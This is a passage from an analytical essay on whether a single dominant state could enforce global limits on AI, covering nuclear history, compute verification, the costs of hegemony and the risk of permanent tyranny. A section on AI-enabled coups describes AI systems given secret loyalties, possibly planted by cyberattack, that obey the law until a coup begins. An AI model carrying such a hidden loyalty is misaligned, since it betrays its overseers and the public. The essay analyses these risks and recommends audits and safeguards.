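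*aB* > *C* + *K*

In the example, the 40 per cent state has 10 left to spend on compulsion. If subduing one holdout would cost more than that, the hegemon will leave it alone, and then has no reason to spend the 30 either. If the danger were greater and *B* were 1,000, the same state could spend up to 370 on compulsion. But when the holdout has nuclear weapons, *K* includes the risk of nuclear war.

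### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the United States had nine atomic bombs in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but it did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile the Red Army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

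The United States first tried to control nuclear technology by consent. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect all countries. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working.

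The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order, banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before setting up any system of control, and it refused to give up its veto. Each side wanted the other to take the risk first. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have had to admit foreign inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb, and accept the judgement of a body in which America's friends had a majority. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not pass the Security Council against Soviet opposition. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945.

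Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leader of the movement for nuclear disarmament, argued several times that the United States should use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to force the Soviet Union into a system of international control, by threatening war if it refused. He hoped the threat would be enough but accepted that it might not be. His reasoning was close to the case for a hegemon. He thought the danger would become permanent once two hostile powers had the bomb, and that only the United States could prevent that, for a few years at most.

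American leaders never adopted preventive war, partly because their arsenal was small and partly because a democracy that had just sent its soldiers home had little desire to start a war. Many officials also considered preventive war immoral, and they thought they had more time. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for one. Spies had helped the Soviet project, but Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

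In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thinks the United States might in theory have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton, either by building up its arsenal and threatening a first strike, or by bargaining for a United Nations that had no vetoes and sole control of nuclear weapons. He says human organizations might pass up such a chance because they may have limited ambitions, be unsure of success, fail to agree among themselves, or be unwilling to accept the losses involved. A superintelligent AI might not be held back by any of these, so he does not take American restraint as evidence that an AI would show restraint too.

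For a hegemon run by people, though, the inhibitions matter a great deal. The qualities that kept Washington from threatening to destroy Soviet cities were good, but they also made it useless as an enforcer. A government ruthless enough to carry out Russell's threat might have been frightening to leave in charge of the world's only nuclear weapons. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* points out that the only time anyone dropped atomic bombs on an enemy, one country had a monopoly on them. That is a single case at the end of a world war, but it counts against assuming that a technology is safe once only one state has it.

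### Enforcement without a monopoly

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. Bostrom partly credits treaties and efforts against proliferation. American pressure contributed most where Washington had something to withhold. In the mid-1970s it used South Korea's dependence on American protection to make Seoul give up its plans for a bomb. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected, it made Taiwan shut down the reactor at the centre of its programme. It had less success with Israel, which accepted limited American visits to its reactor at Dimona in the 1960s but still built nuclear weapons.

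Enemies were harder to stop. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The administration negotiated a freeze instead. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Although North Korea was poor and far weaker than the United States, its ability to retaliate against Seoul had deterred the United States from stopping the nuclear program by force.

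A dominant state can also go to war over a weapons programme that no longer exists. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction, and its own investigators concluded the next year that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The invasion and its aftermath killed about 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. International inspectors had worked in Iraq until days before the invasion and had found no revived nuclear programme, but they had no power to stop the invasion. If a hegemon can act without anyone's consent, no one else can correct its mistakes, and other countries have less reason to comply if they could be punished anyway.

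Iran was closer to a bomb than Iraq had been. In June 2025, during an Israeli bombing campaign, the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites. The strikes did heavy damage, but Iran then stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Bombing can destroy buildings but not the knowledge of how to rebuild them, and it can deprive the attacker of its best source of information about what remains.

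### Is a world with one superpower peaceful?

This record bears on an older dispute about how a single superpower affects the risk of war. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that American power after the Cold War was peaceful and durable. The United States was so far ahead in every kind of power that no other state could hope to challenge it, which removed the usual cause of the largest wars. Geography also helped, because oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, while China, Russia and the rest are neighbours. Any of them that armed to counter the United States would alarm the countries next door first.

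Events in the following decade fitted this well. In *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal issue on a later book by Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks, one contributor finds it surprising that the invasion of Iraq provoked so little resistance. China and Russia signed no formal agreement against the United States, and the European opposition produced only a widely mocked "chocolate summit" of France, Germany and a few others. Yet the other powers together had more than enough economic strength to counterbalance the United States.

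Nuno Monteiro replied to Wohlforth in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12) by counting wars. Great powers spent 18 per cent of their years at war when there were several of them, and 16 per cent during the Cold War. After the Cold War, the United States was the only great power, and it was at war for 13 of 22 years, or 59 per cent. The chance of a war involving a great power starting in a given year rose from about 4 per cent to 18 per cent.

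Those percentages come from only four wars, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and two long occupations account for most of the years at war. None was between great powers, the kind of war that could end civilization. Wohlforth and Monteiro can therefore both be right, because a single superpower may prevent the worst wars and still fight many smaller ones.

Monteiro's explanation for the smaller wars is a bigger problem for the idea that a hegemon could control technology. A weak state that quarrels with the only superpower has no rival great power to protect it, so it has a strong reason to get nuclear weapons, and the superpower has a reason to attack before it gets them. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government in 2011, while North Korea kept its programme and its government is still in power. If hegemony makes a forbidden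 technology more valuable to everyone the hegemon threatens, some of the hegemon's enforcement only offsets demand that hegemony created.

### Chips, data centres and research

A state that wanted to limit AI everywhere would probably start with chips, because few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Anyone who controls this supply chain can slow a rival without using force. But neither company is American, so the United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to control it. The targets can also retaliate. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* reports that the United States is softening its economic threats to persuade adversaries not to cripple vital parts of the American economy.

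Large data centres are hard to hide, and they are concentrated in a few countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single American site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Italy, South Korea and Australia have no publicly known major AI data centres in operation. For now, a hegemon would therefore have few foreign sites to inspect outside China, which has nuclear weapons.

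Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner uses it for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measurements of what it can do are imprecise. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to check how chips are used in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the snapshots matched the record.

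Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden project, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. However, inspectors can only sample chips they know about, and a secret data centre full of smuggled chips would escape inspection. The method therefore also depends on tracking every advanced chip from the factory onwards.

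Better algorithms could make even perfect tracking of chips inadequate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and this rate continues, it would need about 1,600 in four years and 24 in eight, even if chips did not improve. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, and some of the gains may appear only in very large projects. Even at a slower rate, the number of chips needed would fall within a couple of decades to what an ordinary company's server room could hold.

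To stay ahead, the hegemon would have to keep lowering the limit and widening its inspections, or restrict the research that produces better algorithms. Research is the hardest to police. In Bostrom's scenario of easily made atomic bombs, the American government tries to ban nuclear physics but can't explain the ban without revealing the secret. Physicists who lost their jobs speculate about the reason, someone leaks the secret, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently. AI research needs less equipment than physics, and a better algorithm may be short enough to send by email.

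The enforcing government would also depend on the companies it was meant to restrain. Segal observes that private laboratories hold most of the knowledge about what the best models can do, and the government spends much less on AI. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while Washington budgeted about $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in 2025. A hegemon could use AI to search satellite images and shipping records for hidden data centres, which might restore some control if the government could trust the AI.

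### The cost of staying dominant

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Gilpin argued that the cost of upholding an international order tends to grow faster than the dominant state's ability to pay. The state's rivals copy its technology, its allies let it bear the cost, and its citizens want the money spent at home. A hegemon would face this problem for longer if it had to keep a technology banned permanently than if it only had to win a single race.

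Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt apply a similar argument to AI in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises their view that empires seldom fall to an outside enemy and more often exhaust themselves defending what they hold. The editors' introduction to a partial Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), describes the essay's "trilemma", in which a great power can probably afford only two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and a generous welfare state. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than on defence.

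A technological breakthrough can erode a dominant state's lead, even if that state makes the breakthrough itself. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much better than earlier battleships that it made them all obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany now had to match only the ships Britain had built since 1906, rather than a century of British shipbuilding. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914 to stay ahead. A breakthrough in AI could likewise make the leader's older advantages worthless, including its data centres, and give rivals a new chance to catch up.

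The financial part of the argument is weaker. Andrew Watt objects that debt is not a crushing burden for a government that issues the currency it owes, and that the real limit is what a country can produce. On that measure, the United States has problems too. *American Power* (Wu 2026), a Chinese assessment published by the Carnegie Endowment, points to inadequate electricity supplies for data centres, declining manufacturing, and the lack so far of a great leap in productivity from AI. Wu Xinbo also thinks Washington's frequent use of the dollar as a weapon is eroding foreign investors' confidence in the currency. If so, each use of financial pressure to enforce a rule leaves less pressure available for the next. Wu writes from the rival's side, but American analysts also worry about the power shortage.

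Wu adds that a country's "soft power", the respect and goodwill it enjoys abroad, makes other governments more willing to support its aims. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt write that the empires that lasted longest relied on informal cooperation with local elites, while those that depended heavily on force tended to be short-lived. A hegemon that had to inspect data centres in dozens of countries for decades would need help from local officials, who would be more likely to give it if they thought the hegemon's rules were fair.

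## Liberty under a dominant state and the risk of permanent rule

A hegemon that could enforce a ban in every country could enforce other things too, and nobody could limit it to the ban. Bostrom accepts that strong global governance and surveillance carry such dangers, and most of those he lists look worse when one state holds the power.

### The checks that would disappear

Bostrom writes that surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its opinions on every part of life. People who thought everything they said was on the record might stop saying anything unusual. A world authority would be more remote than a national government, so some people would consider it less legitimate, and it might drift away from the public interest. It would also be a "single point of failure", because if the wrong ideology took hold, it might never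 allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Bostrom has in mind a world government, which could at least give everyone a vote, whereas a hegemon would answer at most to its own citizens.

Bostrom's 2005 paper on singletons explains how a divided world can correct a state's mistakes. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system today, others overtake it. Some of its people leave, foreign technology filters in, and reformers can point to countries that are doing better. In the worst cases other states invade. None of this would work against a bad singleton. Bostrom replies that a singleton need not be monolithic, and that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of different societies within itself. That is a fair answer to the worry about stagnation but a weaker one to the worry about tyranny, because a singleton that turned bad could stop permitting the variety.

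A hegemon that suppressed a single weapon and otherwise left other countries alone would preserve most of these checks. Japan and Denmark would still govern themselves, and people could still move between them. But the more a technology requires policing individuals, the less this would protect them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government. Moving also wouldn't free anyone from a rule that a hegemon enforced everywhere.

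Bostrom describes the most intense form this policing might take. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor the recordings, and officers would step in when it flagged something suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring all of humanity would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Governments could build such a system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he calls that "turnkey totalitarianism" and grants that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a much worse one built in a panic. After a few cities had been destroyed, he thinks, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Under a hegemon, though, one government would control every other country's surveillance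 system.

### Freedom at someone else's discretion

Republican philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome, would object to a hegemon even if it never abused its power. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your life as they please. An enslaved man whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. He has reason to flatter the master and keep his opinions to himself.

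This objection applies even to a hegemon that does almost nothing. Bostrom's hegemon needs only the *ability* to impose its will in a sufficiently dire emergency, and that ability is what Pettit objects to. The hegemon would also decide what counts as an emergency, and a legal limit would help only if somebody else could enforce it.

Foreigners would have the least protection. If the United States were the hegemon, about 96 per cent of humanity would have no vote for its government. Americans could also go to court, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A 2008 surveillance act made the same distinction by letting American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A president might even gain votes by treating foreigners badly to keep Americans slightly safer.

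A world without a hegemon also exposes people to domination. If a foreign government can start a nuclear war, or a careless laboratory can release a plague, everyone already lives at somebody's mercy. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that republican thinkers feared both anarchy and hierarchy, because people can lose their security to a violent neighbour or to a ruler with too much power. Their remedy was for states to restrain one another. Deudney and Singh have since applied this tradition to superintelligence. By its reasoning, a state that ended a dangerous race by winning it would replace the threat of anarchy with the threat of hierarchy.

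Superintelligence would also make a dominant state harder to restrain. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Courts and parliaments can restrain officials partly because they understand what the officials are doing. If a hegemon's AI predicted that a laboratory in Brazil was about to cause a catastrophe, the Brazilian government might be unable to check the prediction.

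### How such rule could become permanent

According to *Stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed succession have brought down most totalitarian states. No other state could defeat a secure hegemon in war, and AI could let it suppress resistance and prevent failed successions.

East Germany shows that surveillance alone isn't enough to keep a regime in power. Its secret police, the Stasi, had roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people and knew a great deal about the opposition. But when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A regime with automated police and soldiers would not depend on thousands of people being willing to shoot their fellow citizens. It would not need as many informers either, since AI could monitor everyone at once.

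In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if it finds successors who still believe in it. He points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or it will fall behind, and what they learn tends to weaken their faith. A regime without rivals could keep its elite ignorant. In a preview of the chapter for Econlib (2005), Caplan named movement towards world government as the great political danger.

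Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one was left. He calls these figures guesses, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The gap between the two conditional figures matters more than either figure. It is unclear where a hegemony would fall between the two, because it could leave nearly 200 countries on the map with very little independence.

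Caplan was writing about human rulers, who die and have to be replaced. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider a regime that entrusts its goals to an AI instead. A regime is locked in when nobody can any longer remove it or change its values. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the founders' wishes differently. But an AI is digital, so a regime could keep many exact copies of the system that embodied its goals, compare them to catch errors, and restore the original if one began to change. It could also ask an unaltered copy about new questions. Other AIs would do the work and the policing. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, unless something from outside interfered.

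The claim is only that permanent tyranny is feasible, not that it is likely. It also requires AI that reliably does what its makers want, so progress on alignment, which almost everyone in this debate hopes for, would remove one obstacle to it. The same technique could lock in a decent constitution, though even that might preserve mistakes nobody had noticed yet.

### Seizing the hegemon from within

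Even people who trust the present government of a would-be hegemon have to consider who might take it over. A group that seized a hegemon would gain its power over the rest of the world, including the foreign governments that can shelter opponents and apply pressure when a group seizes an ordinary country.

Coups have always needed a lot of cooperation. In a note on nuclear command, Bostrom mentions that during the Soviet coup of August 1991 the plotters at one point had all three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. The coup still collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

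Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. The head of a government or an AI company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were openly loyal to one person. Someone could also build in a secret loyalty, so that the systems obeyed the law until the coup began. An AI workforce may consist of copies of a few systems, so corrupting those few might be enough. If a small group had exclusive access to the best AI, it would have an enormous staff of strategists, propagandists and hackers that nobody else could match. Amadori and colleagues call sudden seizures of this kind "snap coups", and add that an outsider might also plant a secret loyalty through a cyberattack.

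This makes the character of the winning state a less reliable guide to how it would rule than it seems, and weakens the comparison between American democracy and Chinese autocracy that advocates of an American lead usually make. A democracy's restraint depends on many people who can refuse an order, and a race for dominance gives it reasons to concentrate its best AI in a few hands and keep it secret. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit it for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. These safeguards are much easier to put in place before AI systems are running the army.

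### Is the protection worth the risk?

An invented example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that without a hegemon there is a 20 per cent chance of devastation. With one, the chance falls to 5 per cent, but there is an additional 30 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If devastation would be as bad as *D* and tyranny as bad as *T*, hegemony is worth it only if:

0.15*D* > 0.30*T*

In other words, tyranny has to be less than half as bad as devastation.

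That may sound plausible if devastation means billions of deaths, but Bostrom's threshold also includes disasters from which humanity would recover. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third or more of its people, over twice the share he requires. A permanent tyranny, by definition, doesn't end. If only one devastation in ten were unrecoverable, and permanent losses matter most, hegemony would reduce the chance of unrecoverable devastation by 1.5 percentage points and raise the chance of permanent tyranny by 30. For hegemony to be worthwhile, tyranny would then have to be less than a twentieth as bad as an unrecoverable devastation. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis that covers only extinction and the permanent blighting of humanity's potential. *Singleton*, an essay on one-world government, points out that a stable worldwide tyranny would itself be an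 existential risk.

A longer time horizon can favour hegemony. If the 20 per cent risk recurred every century, the chance of at least one devastation within five centuries would be 67 per cent without a hegemon and 23 per cent with one. If the danger of tyranny arose only once, when the hegemon took power, hegemony would be worth it as long as tyranny was less than about 1.5 times as bad as devastation. But that danger would probably recur, since any later government might abuse its position.

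Nobody knows the real numbers. The 30 per cent is close to Caplan's figure for a world with one country, but his covers a thousand years. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy guesses that under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent, but still thinks the danger is bad enough to count heavily against having one.

The philosopher Michael Huemer is a libertarian, but in *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer, 2020) he says he has found one important argument against liberty that is hard to answer. The argument is that technology is putting more and more destructive power within reach of ordinary people, and sooner or later some of them will use it. He defends only "a pretty intrusive state", without concentration camps or bans on criticising the government, and he published the argument partly in the hope that a reader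 could refute it. According to a comment on *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, he still called it the strongest argument for a strong state in a 2021 interview. His reasoning supports intrusive policing within each country, but it supports a hegemon only if some countries refuse to do that policing and nothing milder would persuade them.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that he had yet to see data showing a rise in the harm that individuals and small groups can do. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Sandberg found that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles, and that they needed large support teams. This is good evidence against a steady trend towards easy mass destruction. It is weaker evidence against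 a black ball, which would be a sudden break with the past, and it doesn't address the danger from governments that already have large support teams.

Hanson also objects to the method of reasoning from extreme, unlikely scenarios, which he worries will make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. There are also extreme scenarios in which strong governance causes the disaster, and he thinks someone should look as hard for unfamiliar harms of governance as Bostrom has for unfamiliar benefits. Caplan agrees, and warns that "moderation and inaction are underrated". That advice has worked well for countries when they could correct their mistakes later. It is less reassuring when one mistake would be fatal, although creating a permanent hegemon might also be a fatal mistake.

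### Sharing the power

Some proposals would limit what a dominant authority could do. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system works only if several independent parties give permission, and each official sees no more than the job requires. The cryptography may well be possible, but keeping the parties independent of a state that could replace them looks harder.

Others would share the power from the start. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider what should happen if the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. They suggest that a coalition of democracies run the project, so that if one member became authoritarian the others could oppose it. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that no country could gain power by rapidly multiplying its population,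 perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the original agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while then including all of humanity multiplies it by less than a hundred. This is a reasonable way to count the range of values in government, but it would be little consolation to the billions left out. They would depend on the coalition's promises, which would be hardest to believe if the coalition had become unstoppable. MacAskill concedes in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* that a coalition would be less legitimate than a UN project and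 less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to racing or conflict. He prefers a coalition mainly because it is more feasible.

Jordan Ryan (2026) makes a similar criticism, in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, of Dario Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate their AI rules and keep advanced chips from adversaries. He argues that the coalition would struggle to verify what non-members were doing, and that countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in writing. An AI-designed plague would not stop at the coalition's borders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, by contrast, were meant for rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next big leap in AI, and a broadly based body to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits that verification is difficult.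 In 2001 the United States abandoned negotiations on biological weapons inspections after a decade. A body with real power over AI would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments.

MacAskill's *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), also published by Forethought, proposes an agreement with the leading state while it still has reason to bargain. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for a month once a panel of experts judged that AI progress was about to accelerate dramatically. Any country that verifiably paused too could send delegates, and together they would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy. The panel would have to act before one country was so far ahead that it could disregard the others' threats. MacAskill expects that the United States would still be "calling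 the shots", much as it wrote most of the UN Charter. He acknowledges the most serious objection, which is that soon after signing, the United States might be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. He answers that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could require all further AI development to take place in an international project. Only the international project would give other countries leverage over the United States.

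Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather stop the race before anyone wins. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit AI training and ban dangerous research. They think this would work technically if governments adopted it today, but say the political will doesn't exist.

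The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. A framework that included every country would answer Ryan's complaint about legitimacy, but negotiating one could take years. The General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the treaty was not ready to sign until 1968. Guterres cannot compel anyone, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.
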